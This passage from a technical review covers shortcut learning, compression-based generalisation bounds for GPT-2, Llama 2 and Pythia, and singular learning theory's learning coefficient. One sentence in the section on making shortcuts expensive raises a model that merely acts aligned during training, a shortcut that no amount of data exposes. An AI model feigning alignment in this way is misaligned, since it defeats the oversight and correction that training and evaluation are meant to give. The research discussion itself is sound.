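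Both theorems concern the best possible weights, which training may not find. On a small dataset, the constant $c$ can also outweigh any saving. Shaw and colleagues therefore tested the second code on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They trained 42-layer Transformers on 100,000 strings of up to 20 digits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 digits. For comparison, they wrote a set of weights by hand, using a program that translates algorithms into Transformer weights.

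| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Loss only | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Whole message | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Handwritten | Whole message | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks classified every training string correctly. The general solution's description is less than a thousandth as long as the others', so the objective strongly favours it, but training from random weights did not get close to it. Listing the 100,000 training labels would take only about 100,000 bits, so the trained network was a much worse compression of the labels than a plain list.

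The trained network in the table used Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. A network trained with plain stochastic gradient descent did worse. It took 2.4 million bits for the weights and 158,000 for the labels, and its 49.6% accuracy on longer strings was no better than guessing.

A smaller experiment suggests one cause. Shaw and colleagues trained a two-layer network to copy four binary digits. The best trained version needed 337 bits in total, while a version with handwritten weights needed 99. In the trained version, the mixture of bell curves had merged into one broad peak, which needs many bits to describe weights clustered at a few separate values. Better starting points or other optimisers might prevent this, but the team did not search them exhaustively. Researchers have an objective that favours short descriptions, but no known way of minimising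 it reliably finds them, even on a task whose solution is known.

### Where the shortcut and the intended rule disagree

Better optimisation would not remove the problem of shortcuts, and might make it worse. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended one on every training input and has a shorter description. When a shortcut exists, a learner that always found the shortest rule consistent with its data would never choose the intended one.

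The standard guarantee for short rules cannot detect the mistake. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any rule of $\ell$ bits that fits all $n$ training examples has an error rate of at most

$$\frac{\ell \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

on new examples from the same source. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, a 200-bit true rule has a guaranteed error below about 1.4%. A 20-bit shortcut that also fits all 10,000 has a guaranteed error below about 0.2%, so the wrong rule has the better guarantee. Both guarantees are correct. They cover only data like the training data, where the two rules almost always agree, and leave open what happens on inputs where the shortcut fails.

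Yang, Li and colleagues tested this on nested arithmetic problems, with all answers reduced to their last digit. One Transformer read the full written working at every step, while a second with the same architecture read only the subproblem it was solving. The team planted shortcuts in the working. In one case, a value returned by an inner calculation always equalled the final answer during training. Both Transformers scored 100% on new problems with the same coincidence. When the team removed the coincidence, the Transformer that read everything fell to 7.0%, and 92.7% of its answers were the planted value. The one that read only the subproblem scored 87.3%.

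Five other planted shortcuts gave similar results. Across all six, once the shortcut failed, the Transformer with the full view had an accuracy between 0.3% and 14.7%, and the Transformer with the irrelevant text hidden had one between 86.0% and 99.7%. The experiments measured accuracy and how often the answers followed the shortcut, but not the length of either rule. They show that a network can learn a shortcut even though its architecture could represent the intended rule, but the claim that it does so because the shortcut is shorter rests on the theory. Hiding the irrelevant text requires designers to know in advance which text is irrelevant.

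### Making the shortcut expensive

Defenders of simplicity bias reply that the data are at fault. A shortcut gives a short description only while it keeps predicting the labels, and more varied data contain more cases where it fails. Marty and colleagues themselves say that more diverse training environments should make the switch to the robust rule happen earlier. In the numerical example, lowering the shortcut's accuracy from 90% to 75% moves the switch from 384 examples to 222, and at 50% the shortcut doesn't help for any number of examples.

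*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds a similar threshold in a linear model with one intended feature and one shortcut. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples, the model favours the shortcut only when the shortcut's strength times $(2\alpha - 1)$ exceeds the intended feature's strength. For example, the model favours a shortcut twice as strong as the intended feature only if the shortcut agrees with the label in more than 75% of the examples.

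A balanced dataset may not be necessary. If the 20-bit shortcut is right 99% of the time, the switch comes at 2,228 examples, of which about 22 contradict the shortcut. At 90% accuracy it takes about 38 contradicting examples, and at 75% about 55. A few dozen counterexamples are enough in each case, provided the whole dataset is large. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes how this could happen during training. Once a network has fitted the examples that agree with the shortcut, they hardly change its weights, so the few exceptions have more influence and can push a capable network towards the robust rule.

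Pretraining might also help, by shortening the description of the intended rule. Marty and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a network already trained on diverse data has absorbed part of the rule and needs fewer bits to complete it. If pretraining cut the true rule in the example from 200 bits to 50, the switch would come at 64 examples.

The reply is convincing for shortcuts that the new data contradict. A shortcut that holds throughout training takes 20 bits to describe whether there are a thousand examples or a billion, so more data never makes the true rule the shorter description. A model that merely acts aligned raises the same problem. The data also need the right kind of variety. In the watermark experiment, the team balanced the two colour codes perfectly, which made colour useless as a shortcut, but with enough data the networks still learned to combine colour with the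 watermarks.

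## Generalisation guarantees from compressed language models

The guarantee for short rules in the last section covered only rules that fit every training example. No language model does that, because the next token of a text is partly unpredictable. A more general version allows for errors and puts a limit on any model's generalisation gap that depends on the length of the model's compressed description. Researchers have used it to prove that some language models do better than guessing on text they have not seen.

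### From description length to a guarantee

Start with a single model, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Suppose its loss on any example lies within a range of width $\Delta$ (for a count of right and wrong answers, $\Delta = 1$). On $n$ independent examples, its average loss will probably be close to its expected loss on new examples from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance of a bad surprise. The probability that the expected loss exceeds the average by $t$ or more is at most

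$$e^{-2nt^2/\Delta^2} .$$

A trained model breaks the first condition because training selected it for doing well on these same examples. With enough candidates, one will do well by luck. The solution is to make the inequality hold for every candidate at once.

We fix a code for models in advance, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and give a model with a $K$-bit codeword the weight $2^{-K}$. This is the probability that a series of fair coin flips begins with that codeword. Since a series can begin with at most one codeword, the weights of all the models add up to at most 1.

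Now give each model its own margin $t$, chosen so that its probability of failure is at most $\delta \cdot 2^{-K}$. Setting the expression above equal to this and solving for $t$ gives the margin. The chance that at least one model exceeds its margin is no more than the sum of all these probabilities, which is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} ,$$

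including whichever one training picks.

For a compressed model of 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, the margin with 10 million independent examples is about 0.59 of the loss range, which is nearly useless. With a billion examples it is about 0.059. Allowing for training errors makes the guarantee weaker. For the 200-bit rule from the last section, which fitted 10,000 examples perfectly, the guaranteed maximum error rises from about 1.4% to 8.5% under this formula.

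In the random-label experiment, a network that reproduces 50,000 random CIFAR10 labels needs at least about 166,000 bits, so the formula gives a margin of at least 1.07. This only guarantees an error rate below 107% or more, which is vacuous, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing general. $K$ does not have to be the smallest possible, since a larger $K$ only weakens the guarantee.

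This is the simplest member of a family called PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which McAllester introduced in the late 1990s. If every model in a finite class gets the same weight, the formula turns into the textbook bound, which depends only on the size of the class, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out. The full PAC-Bayes version covers a model drawn at random from a distribution $Q$ of good models. Writing $P$ for the weights fixed in advance, it replaces $K$ by

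$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_h Q(h)\log_2\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)} .$$

If any of 1,000 equally weighted networks would do equally well, the message need not specify which one, and this saves about 10 bits.

### From image classifiers to language models

Describing a model by its raw weights makes the margin too large to be useful. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million weights, or about two billion bits at 16 bits each. With ten million documents as the examples, the margin would be 8.3 times the loss range. Reducing it to a tenth of the range would require a description of about 290,000 bits, or about one bit for every 430 weights.

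Researchers first met this problem with image classifiers. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) found that networks trained on correctly labelled handwritten digits had non-vacuous bounds, while those trained on noisy labels had vacuous ones. Arora and colleagues (2018) and Zhou and colleagues (2019) then derived bounds from compression, and Zhou's group did so at ImageNet scale. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) recounts that by 2022, a team led by Sanae Lotfi could guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR10 for a network with millions of weights.

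Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) set out to solve three difficulties that language models add in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. The tokens of a text depend on one another, so they are not independent examples. The loss has no upper limit, so $\Delta$ is infinite. Language models also have far more weights than the image classifiers.

### Fitting GPT-2 into a small file

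To address the first difficulty, Lotfi and colleagues treat each document as one example and define its loss as the average number of bits per token.

The loss can be infinite because a model may give almost no probability to the token that actually comes next. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mix the model's prediction $p_\theta$ with a uniform guess over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

$$p_h = (1-\alpha)\,p_\theta + \frac{\alpha}{V} .$$

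No token now has a probability below $\alpha/V$, and the loss stays within a range of width $\Delta = \log_2(1 + (1-\alpha)V/\alpha)$. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the range is about 18.8 bits, and the mixing raises the loss by at most 0.15 bits per token. A smaller $\alpha$ raises the loss less but widens the range, to 28.9 bits at $\alpha = 0.0001$. The team tried eight values of $\alpha$ for each model and kept the best, and recording that choice adds three bits to the model's description.

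To get the description short enough, they did not compress a finished GPT-2. They trained new models from scratch within a very small set of possible weights, using a method they call SubLoRA. It combines two ideas:

1. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix at its random starting value and trains only an added product of two thin matrices. At rank 4, a 768 by 768 matrix then has 6,144 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. The team did this for some of the attention matrices and the last layer, and left all other weights at their starting values.
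2. Subspace training produces all of these LoRA numbers from a much shorter vector $w$, by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix $P$.

The complete weights are therefore

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \mathrm{LoRA}(Pw) .$$

A receiver can recreate the starting weights $\theta_0$ and the matrix $P$ from a random seed, so the message needs to contain little more than $w$. The team tried lengths of $w$ between 5,000 and 200,000.

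Towards the end of training, they rounded each entry of $w$ to one of 11 or 17 values and kept adjusting both the entries and the allowed values so that the network could adapt to the rounding. They then used arithmetic coding, which gives common values shorter codes. With 11 values, an entry takes at most about 3.5 bits, so 50,000 entries take at most 173,000 bits, or 22 kilobytes. With ten million documents and $\alpha = 0.1$, the margin for a file of this size would be about 1.5 bits per token.

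The formula also requires the loss on the whole training set, which would have taken three days to compute on eight graphics processors. Lotfi and colleagues instead estimated it from 10,000 random documents, in 45 minutes on one processor. The estimate adds a second margin for sampling error, which doesn't contain $K$ because the sample is drawn after training has fixed the model. Allowing this step a 5% chance of failure makes the margin about 0.23 bits when the loss has a range of 18.8 bits.

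The table gives the best guarantees for GPT-2 small. It also gives the actual loss on held-out documents for the models with the best loss guarantee.

| Training method | Guaranteed loss (bits per token) | Actual held-out loss | Guaranteed error in naming the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 | 96.41% |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 | 100% |
| Subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 | 96.52% |
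| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 | 100% |
| (Random guessing) | 15.62 | | 99.99% |

The SubLoRA model is guaranteed, except with a small probability of failure, to beat random guessing by 3.5 bits per token. Ordinary training produces a far better model, but the guarantee for that model is vacuous. The SubLoRA model's sample text is mostly strings of "the", "of" and punctuation, with almost no grammatical phrases.

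To test whether the guarantees depend on structure in the text, Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence. The guarantees got weaker, and the one for predicting the exact next token became vacuous.

They also used SubLoRA to fine-tune GPT-2 on two classification tasks. On one of them, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, the guaranteed error was 35.27% when they started from a pretrained model and 71.72% when they started from random weights. Guessing would give 50%. The description length counts only what fine-tuning changed, because the pretrained weights were fixed before anyone looked at the fine-tuning examples.

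The paper's claim about size is less convincing. It reports that larger models are more compressible and have better guarantees, with these figures:

| Weights | Guaranteed loss (bits per token) | Guaranteed top-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 12.12 | 58.34% |
| 354 million | 11.96 | 58.40% |
| 458 million | 11.95 | 58.49% |
| 773 million | 12.10 | 59.25% |
| 849 million | 12.01 | 58.89% |

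A top-100 error means that the right token was not among the model's hundred most likely ones. The loss guarantees differ by only 0.17 bits and do not improve steadily, while the top-100 guarantee is slightly worse for every larger model. Lotfi and colleagues could try only a few settings for the larger models and expect that a fuller search would give better results. Even then, the comparison would show how well networks of different sizes can do with a few tens of kilobytes, not how far a fully trained large model can be compressed.

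### Tokens instead of documents

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (July 2024) count each token as an example in their follow-up paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. OpenWebText, the collection of web pages they used for GPT-2, contains nine billion tokens and far fewer documents. With that many examples, a model of 10 million bits has a margin of only about 2% of the loss range.

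Hoeffding's inequality requires independent terms, and the tokens in a text are not independent. At each position in the text, the follow-up paper takes the model's expected loss over all the tokens that could come next in that context and subtracts its loss on the token that did. This difference is zero on average, whatever came before. The running total of these differences is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Azuma's inequality bounds it in the same way that Hoeffding's bounds a sum of independent terms, and the rest of the derivation stays the same.

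The larger number of examples allows longer descriptions, so extreme compression is no longer worthwhile. On OpenWebText, SubLoRA had a token-level guarantee of 10.49 bits. A version of LoRA that compresses less reached 7.85, and Monarch matrices, which build each large matrix from two sparse ones, reached 7.65. Simply quantizing OpenAI's published GPT-2 small gave the best result, 7.61 bits, and the quantized model writes normal sentences.

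Lotfi and colleagues then downloaded quantized versions of Meta's Llama 2 models and computed guarantees for them on Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. Random guessing would give a loss of 14.97 bits.

| Model | Guaranteed loss at 2 bits per weight | Guaranteed loss at 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 4.49 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 4.52 | 4.96 |
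| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 6.14 | 7.33 |

The team did not know what text Meta had trained these models on, but the inequality still applies because it holds for every model the code can describe, however that model was produced.

All of these guarantees are far from vacuous, but they get weaker as the models grow, because the description gets longer while the number of tokens stays fixed. At 2 bits per weight, the largest model takes up 140 billion bits. With $\alpha = 0.1$, its margin is about 3.6 bits per token, compared with 1.2 for the smallest, and its better predictions are not enough to offset this larger margin.

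The token-level guarantee also covers less than the document-level one, because it concerns only the expected loss on the next token, averaged over the contexts in the dataset. If a document begins "The delegates met in" and continues with "Vienna", the guarantee covers other continuations of that beginning, but not documents that begin differently. A context of several hundred tokens rarely occurs twice, so the guarantee does not cover most of what a user types.

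Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this and give two replies. The first is that most contexts can continue in many ways, so a model cannot do well on redrawn tokens just by memorising the original one. They used Llama 2 to predict the next token and found that many different tokens were often plausible, especially near the start of a text. This probably overestimates how unpredictable text is, because some of a model's uncertainty comes from what it has failed to learn. Where the next token is nearly certain, a memorised answer still counts as a success.

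Their second reply is that the quantity they limit predicts performance on other datasets. They estimated it for GPT-2 models of different sizes and compared it with the models' published results on those datasets. The correlation was 97.9% for accuracy and 99.1% for perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text). But the comparison covers only four models, and they get better at nearly everything as they get larger, so almost any quantity that improves with size would correlate strongly with their results.

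Antibody design suits the token-level guarantee better. Biologists often start from a known antibody and change it one amino acid at a time, so most of the contexts they care about are in the dataset. Models with 94 to 377 million weights had guarantees between 1.62 and 2.41 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for random guessing, and the smallest model had the best guarantee.

The follow-up paper also examines how much a language model must learn for such a guarantee to apply. It compares Markov chains, which are tables of how often each token follows each possible sequence of earlier ones, with quantized versions of GPT-2 small that take only the last few tokens as input.

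| Earlier tokens visible | GPT-2, guaranteed loss | Markov chain, guaranteed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | not measured |

The tables quickly become too long to store, while the network encodes the same regularities more compactly. Its 7.6-bit guarantee is therefore better than simple statistics of neighbouring words can achieve. But increasing the visible context from four tokens to 1,024 improves the guarantee by only 0.3 bits, so the guarantee gives little evidence about anything that depends on longer passages. SubLoRA's token-level guarantee of 10.49 bits only matches that of a table recording which token follows which, and the text it produces is consistent with this.

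### Guarantees that improve with scale

Developers usually train larger models on more data. In their work on the Chinchilla scaling laws, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) recommend increasing the model and the data together, at about 20 training tokens per weight, to get the lowest loss from a given amount of computing power. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, study how the guarantee changes when models are scaled this way.

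Let $N$ be the number of weights, $D$ the number of training tokens and $b$ the number of bits per weight after quantization. The description length per token, measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), is then

$$C \approx \frac{N}{D}\, b \ln 2 .$$

With $N/D$ fixed at 1/20, $C$ depends only on $b$, because a model ten times larger has a description ten times longer but is also trained on ten times as many examples.

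Finzi and colleagues also improve the inequality itself. Azuma's inequality assumes that the loss could swing across its whole range at every token, although it usually varies much less. Their version measures how much it varies. Ideally one would compare each loss with its true expected value in that context, but nobody knows the true probabilities of the next token. They use the value that the model itself expects, which anyone with the model can compute. The resulting guarantee, for the quantized and smoothed model, is

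$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \hat R + C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + (\hat R_q - \hat R) .$$

Here $\hat R$ is the training loss of the original model and $\hat R_q$ is that of the quantized model, so the last term is the increase in training loss caused by quantization. $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies, and $\sqrt{2C}$ is the amount that smoothing adds to the bound.

For a typical case, Finzi and colleagues take $b = 3$, a vocabulary of 50,000 and $C \approx 1/9$. The four terms after $\hat R$ are then about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, or 1.8 nats in total. The training loss is about 2 nats, and the guarantee would be vacuous only above 11 nats. The main gain comes from the first of the four terms, which is proportional to $C$ rather than to its square root. With the same $C$, the margin from Azuma's inequality alone would be at least 2.6 nats.

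They computed the guarantee for the Pythia models, a family with 70 million to 12 billion weights whose training data and intermediate versions are public. For each model, they chose the version that had seen about 20 tokens per weight, or interpolated between versions for the two smallest models, and quantized it to 4 bits. They left out the largest model because its quantization failed. The guarantee improved steadily with model size.

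The shrinking margin accounts for much less of this improvement than the paper's title suggests. The training loss falls with size, and so do the variation of the loss and the harm from quantization, but the variation and quantization terms together amount to a fraction of a nat. The two largest terms, $C \ln V$ and $\sqrt{2C}$, add up to about 2 nats at 4 bits per weight and do not change with size. They would shrink only if larger models needed fewer bits per weight. Finzi and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect this. They also derive a second guarantee from a prequential code. This guarantee is weaker for the Pythia models but improves faster with scale.

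Many developers now train on more than 20 tokens per weight, because smaller models are cheaper to run. This makes $C$ smaller and the guarantee stronger.

### Do the bounds explain generalisation?

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of all three papers on language models, makes the broadest claim for these bounds, arguing that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the individual model that training found, unlike those in the textbook account.

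Wilson illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 150, fitted with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. The fit uses mostly the low powers and predicts well when the data lie on a simple curve, but the same polynomial can also fit pure noise exactly. The networks in the random-label experiment behaved the same way, and this behaviour is not considered mysterious in polynomials. Zhang and colleagues had proposed that a good measure of generalisation must give different values for real and random labels, as the compression bound does.

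This answers the claim that no existing theory could tell the two cases apart, but it does not show that the bound explains why a particular language model works well.

These guarantees give much weaker practical assurance than an ordinary test, so the case for compression bounds has to rest on what they explain. If the held-out loss of 4.35 bits for the normally trained GPT-2 small came from 10,000 documents, Hoeffding's inequality for a single model would guarantee a loss of at most about 4.7 bits after smoothing. SubLoRA's bound is 12.12 bits. The held-out test also covers new documents from the same source, which the token-level guarantees do not.

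One objection to these guarantees is that they cover the compressed model, whose text may be gibberish, while people use the original. Wilson replies that models trained in a small random subspace often perform nearly as well as ordinary ones, that compressibility is informative anyway, and that the newer bounds for language models do not need such drastic compression. The first reply fails for SubLoRA, which loses more than six bits per token. The third is a good reply, because the quantized GPT-2 small writes normally and, in Finzi and colleagues' example, quantization adds only about 0.1 nats to the loss.

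The margins are also very large compared with the generalisation gaps they are meant to explain. Finzi and colleagues note that these gaps tend to be extremely small for language models trained for only a few passes over their data. A limit of 1.8 nats is consistent both with a gap near zero and with a model that generalises badly. Like all such guarantees, these hold only in distribution, so they cannot rule out the shortcuts described in the last section.

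A more basic problem is that a true bound need not explain why a model generalises. The normally trained GPT-2 small generalises well, although its document-level bound is vacuous. A token-level bound on its quantized version is not vacuous, but finding that bound did not change how well the model generalises. Lotfi and colleagues cite Nagarajan and Kolter's 2019 paper, *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, for the point that no guarantee can hold uniformly across everything a large network could compute, because the network can also fit noise. Compression bounds avoid this difficulty by giving each model its own margin. Kolter co-supervised the 2025 scaling paper, so he evidently thinks such bounds are worth having.

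Giving each model its own margin does not settle the question of cause, because the objection that Sterkenburg and colleagues raise about small classes of models applies here too. If someone had happened to give the final GPT-2 a one-bit codeword in advance, its margin would be tiny, however complicated the network is.

A compression-based guarantee depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of code. Wilson replies that this matters little, because a translator between programming languages takes up a few kilobytes at most, which is negligible next to modern datasets. That is right for Kolmogorov complexity, but the codes researchers use in practice differ by much more. For example, storing the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 at 4 bits per weight instead of 2 weakens its guarantee by more than a bit per token.

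The bounds also don't explain why training finds networks with short descriptions under a code fixed in advance, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge. Wilson proposes that, among the weight settings that fit the data, those that compress and generalise well take up far more volume than those that overfit, so almost any search will end up at a compressible one. He cites experiments in which guessing weights at random until the loss was low gave networks that generalised about as well as trained ones. But he calls it an open question why larger models should have a stronger tendency towards compressible solutions.

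## Loss geometry and compressibility in the Pythia models

Wilson uses volume to explain why training finds compressible networks, so testing this explanation on a trained network requires a way to measure the volume around that network. Urdshals and colleagues took such a measure from singular learning theory and used it to derive a description length for neural networks. They then tested whether the measure tracks how far the Pythia language models can be compressed.

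### Flat minima and rescaled weights

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 paper *Flat Minima* gives an early version of the idea that a network in a wide, flat valley of the loss has a shorter description than one in a narrow valley. A weight that can move by only 0.001 before the loss rises noticeably must be stored a hundred times more precisely than one that can move by 0.1, and this takes about 6.6 more bits.

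The usual measure of flatness is curvature, or how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move away from the minimum. Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that one can change the curvature without changing what the network computes. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, and its loss is $(ab-1)^2$. The settings $a=b=1$ and $a=10$, $b=0.1$ give the same outputs, but the curvature in the steepest direction is $2(a^2+b^2)$, which is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. The two networks generalise equally well, so curvature alone cannot explain generalisation.

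### How fast the good region shrinks

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, looks at how volume changes with the loss tolerance. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of all weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. If the loss is a smooth enough function of the weights, then as $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \sim c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1} .$$

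The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025) defines a local version, the LLC, for a single trained network by counting only weight settings near the network's own.

Three losses with two weights each show what the exponent measures. Both weights lie between −1 and 1, so the total area is 4.

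- For $w_1^2+w_2^2$, both weights matter. The good region is a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$ and $m=1$.
- For $w_1^2$, the second weight has no effect. The good region is a strip of area $4\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=1$.
- For $w_1^2w_2^2$, either weight can move freely while the other is zero. The good region is a cross of area $4\sqrt\epsilon\,(1+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\epsilon)$, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$.

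Pointing to a region of area $V$ takes $\log_2(4/V)$ bits if the code gives larger regions shorter names:

| Loss tolerance | $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | $w_1^2$ | $w_1^2w_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.0 bits | 3.3 bits | 1.6 bits |
| 0.0001 | 13.6 bits | 6.6 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 0.000001 | 20.3 bits | 10.0 bits | 7.0 bits |

Making the tolerance a hundred times stricter adds 6.6 bits for the disc and 3.3 for the strip. For the cross, the first hundredfold tightening adds 2.6 bits and the second adds 2.8, and the increase slowly approaches 3.3 with further tightening.

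In a classical statistical model, all $d$ weights matter and $\lambda = d/2$. Neural networks are "singular", meaning that their weights can move in some directions with little or no effect on the loss. A direction in which the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance adds 1/4 to $\lambda$ instead of 1/2. An unused direction, such as a weight leading out of a neuron that always outputs zero, adds nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a solution with a large $\lambda$ as more complex and less degenerate, because a small change to its weights is more likely to raise the loss.

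The exponent $\lambda$ answers the rescaling objection because rescaling does not change it. Near both settings of the $(ab-1)^2$ network, the good region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 at both. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that Lau and colleagues proved that $\lambda$ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. However, the strip is about seven times narrower at the second setting, and this difference appears in the constant $c$, which still matters at any tolerance usable in practice.

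A small $\lambda$ directly shows that a network tolerates errors in its weights, but the network may still be hard to explain. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of an output $a+b-ab$ with trained weights $a=b=1$. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, so each weight is a backup for the other. If $w_1=a-1$ and $w_2=b-1$, the squared error is the cross-shaped loss $w_1^2w_2^2$. A network that used only $a$ would have the loss $w_1^2$. Adding the backup therefore leaves $\lambda$ unchanged and makes the good region larger, even though there is more to explain.

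### A code that gives common functions short names

Urdshals and colleagues turn volume into a two-part code. The sender and receiver share an architecture and agree on a finite list of reference models, chosen so that every model the architecture can express is within $\epsilon$ of one on the list. They measure this distance by the extra code length per example that results from using one model in place of the other. A reference model then gets a codeword of length

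$$\log_2 \frac{\text{volume of all weight settings}}{\text{volume of settings within } \epsilon \text{ of the model}} .$$

Describing a reference model's function takes one bit if half of all weight settings give nearly the same predictions, and about 20 bits if only a millionth do. The architecture fixes this code before anyone sees the data, and functions that many weight settings produce get short descriptions.

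A coarser list shortens the names but makes the data part longer, because the best available model fits less well. With $n$ examples, the best compromise is a tolerance proportional to $1/n$, since the data cannot support finer distinctions. Substituting this into the volume law gives the main theorem. Compared with an ideal code that uses the true distribution of the data, the extra length is

$$R_n = \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1),$$

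where $O(1)$ stands for a remainder that stays bounded as $n$ grows.

With a million examples, each unit of $\lambda$ adds about 20 bits. A model with 1,000 weights that all matter has $\lambda=500$ and needs about 10,000 bits, while one with $\lambda=50$ needs about 1,000 bits. Earlier work on description length covered only the first case, because it assumed that different weights always give different predictions.

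The same number, $\lambda$, governs generalisation, at least for an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible weight setting by how well it explains the data. Watanabe showed that such a learner's expected excess loss on new data is about $\lambda/n$. Here $\lambda$ replaces half the number of weights in the classical formula, and it can be far smaller. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* offers this as an explanation of why large networks generalise at all. The speaker acknowledges that real networks learn by stochastic gradient descent and that treating them as Bayesian learners leaves a gap in the theory.

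For a solution with loss $L$ per example, the leading terms of the whole message are $nL+\lambda\log n$. Between solutions with equal loss, the one with the smaller $\lambda$ gives the shorter message, which is why Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use the LLC to say which algorithm such a learner favours. When the losses differ, the solution that gives the shorter message can depend on the amount of data. Suppose a crude solution has $\lambda=10$ and an accurate one has $\lambda=60$ and a loss 0.01 nats lower. The crude one gives the shorter message up to about 54,500 examples, and the accurate one beyond that. The coloured-digit experiments had a similar switching point, but here the description of the complex solution also gets slowly longer as the amount of data grows.

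The theorem assumes independent examples, a true distribution that the network can represent exactly, and a fixed minimum probability for every outcome. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language and suggest treating each full context window as one example. They also say the framework does not yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

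### From volume to bits per weight

Rounding does not appear in the theorem, so Urdshals and colleagues add what they call a less formal argument. Rounding $d$ weights to a grid with spacing $h$ divides the weight space into cells of volume proportional to $h^d$. They require that a cell be no larger than the good region, which means $h^d \le \epsilon^\lambda$ if we ignore the constant and the logarithmic factor. Since the number of grid values per weight is proportional to $1/h$, the number of bits per weight should be about

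$$b^* \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon} .$$

For a fixed architecture and tolerance, the bits needed should therefore grow in proportion to $\lambda$.

A cell can have the right volume and still not fit inside the good region, which weakens this argument. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the strip for the loss $w_1^2$ has an area of 0.04, the same as a square with sides of 0.2, but it is only 0.02 wide. A square grid fine enough to fit inside it needs 100 values for each weight, or 6.6 bits, while the formula gives 3.3 bits per weight. The formula is right only for a code that uses 6.6 bits for the first weight and none for the second. It describes what an ideal compression method could achieve, whereas rounding every weight to the same grid wastes bits on directions that do not matter.

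### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can compute volumes directly in a space with billions of dimensions. The method that Lau and colleagues proposed draws random weight settings $w$ near the trained weights $w^*$, with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta\,L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right),$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on the data. The first term favours settings with low loss, and the second keeps them close to $w^*$. The estimate is the average rise in loss, multiplied by $n\beta$:

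$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\bigr) .$$

This works because, when the pull towards $w^*$ is weak, each direction in the valley contributes the same amount as in the volume law. A direction in which the loss rises with the square of the distance adds $1/(2n\beta)$ to the average loss of the random draws, however steep it is, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2. A direction in which the loss rises with the fourth power contributes 1/4, and an unused direction contributes nothing.

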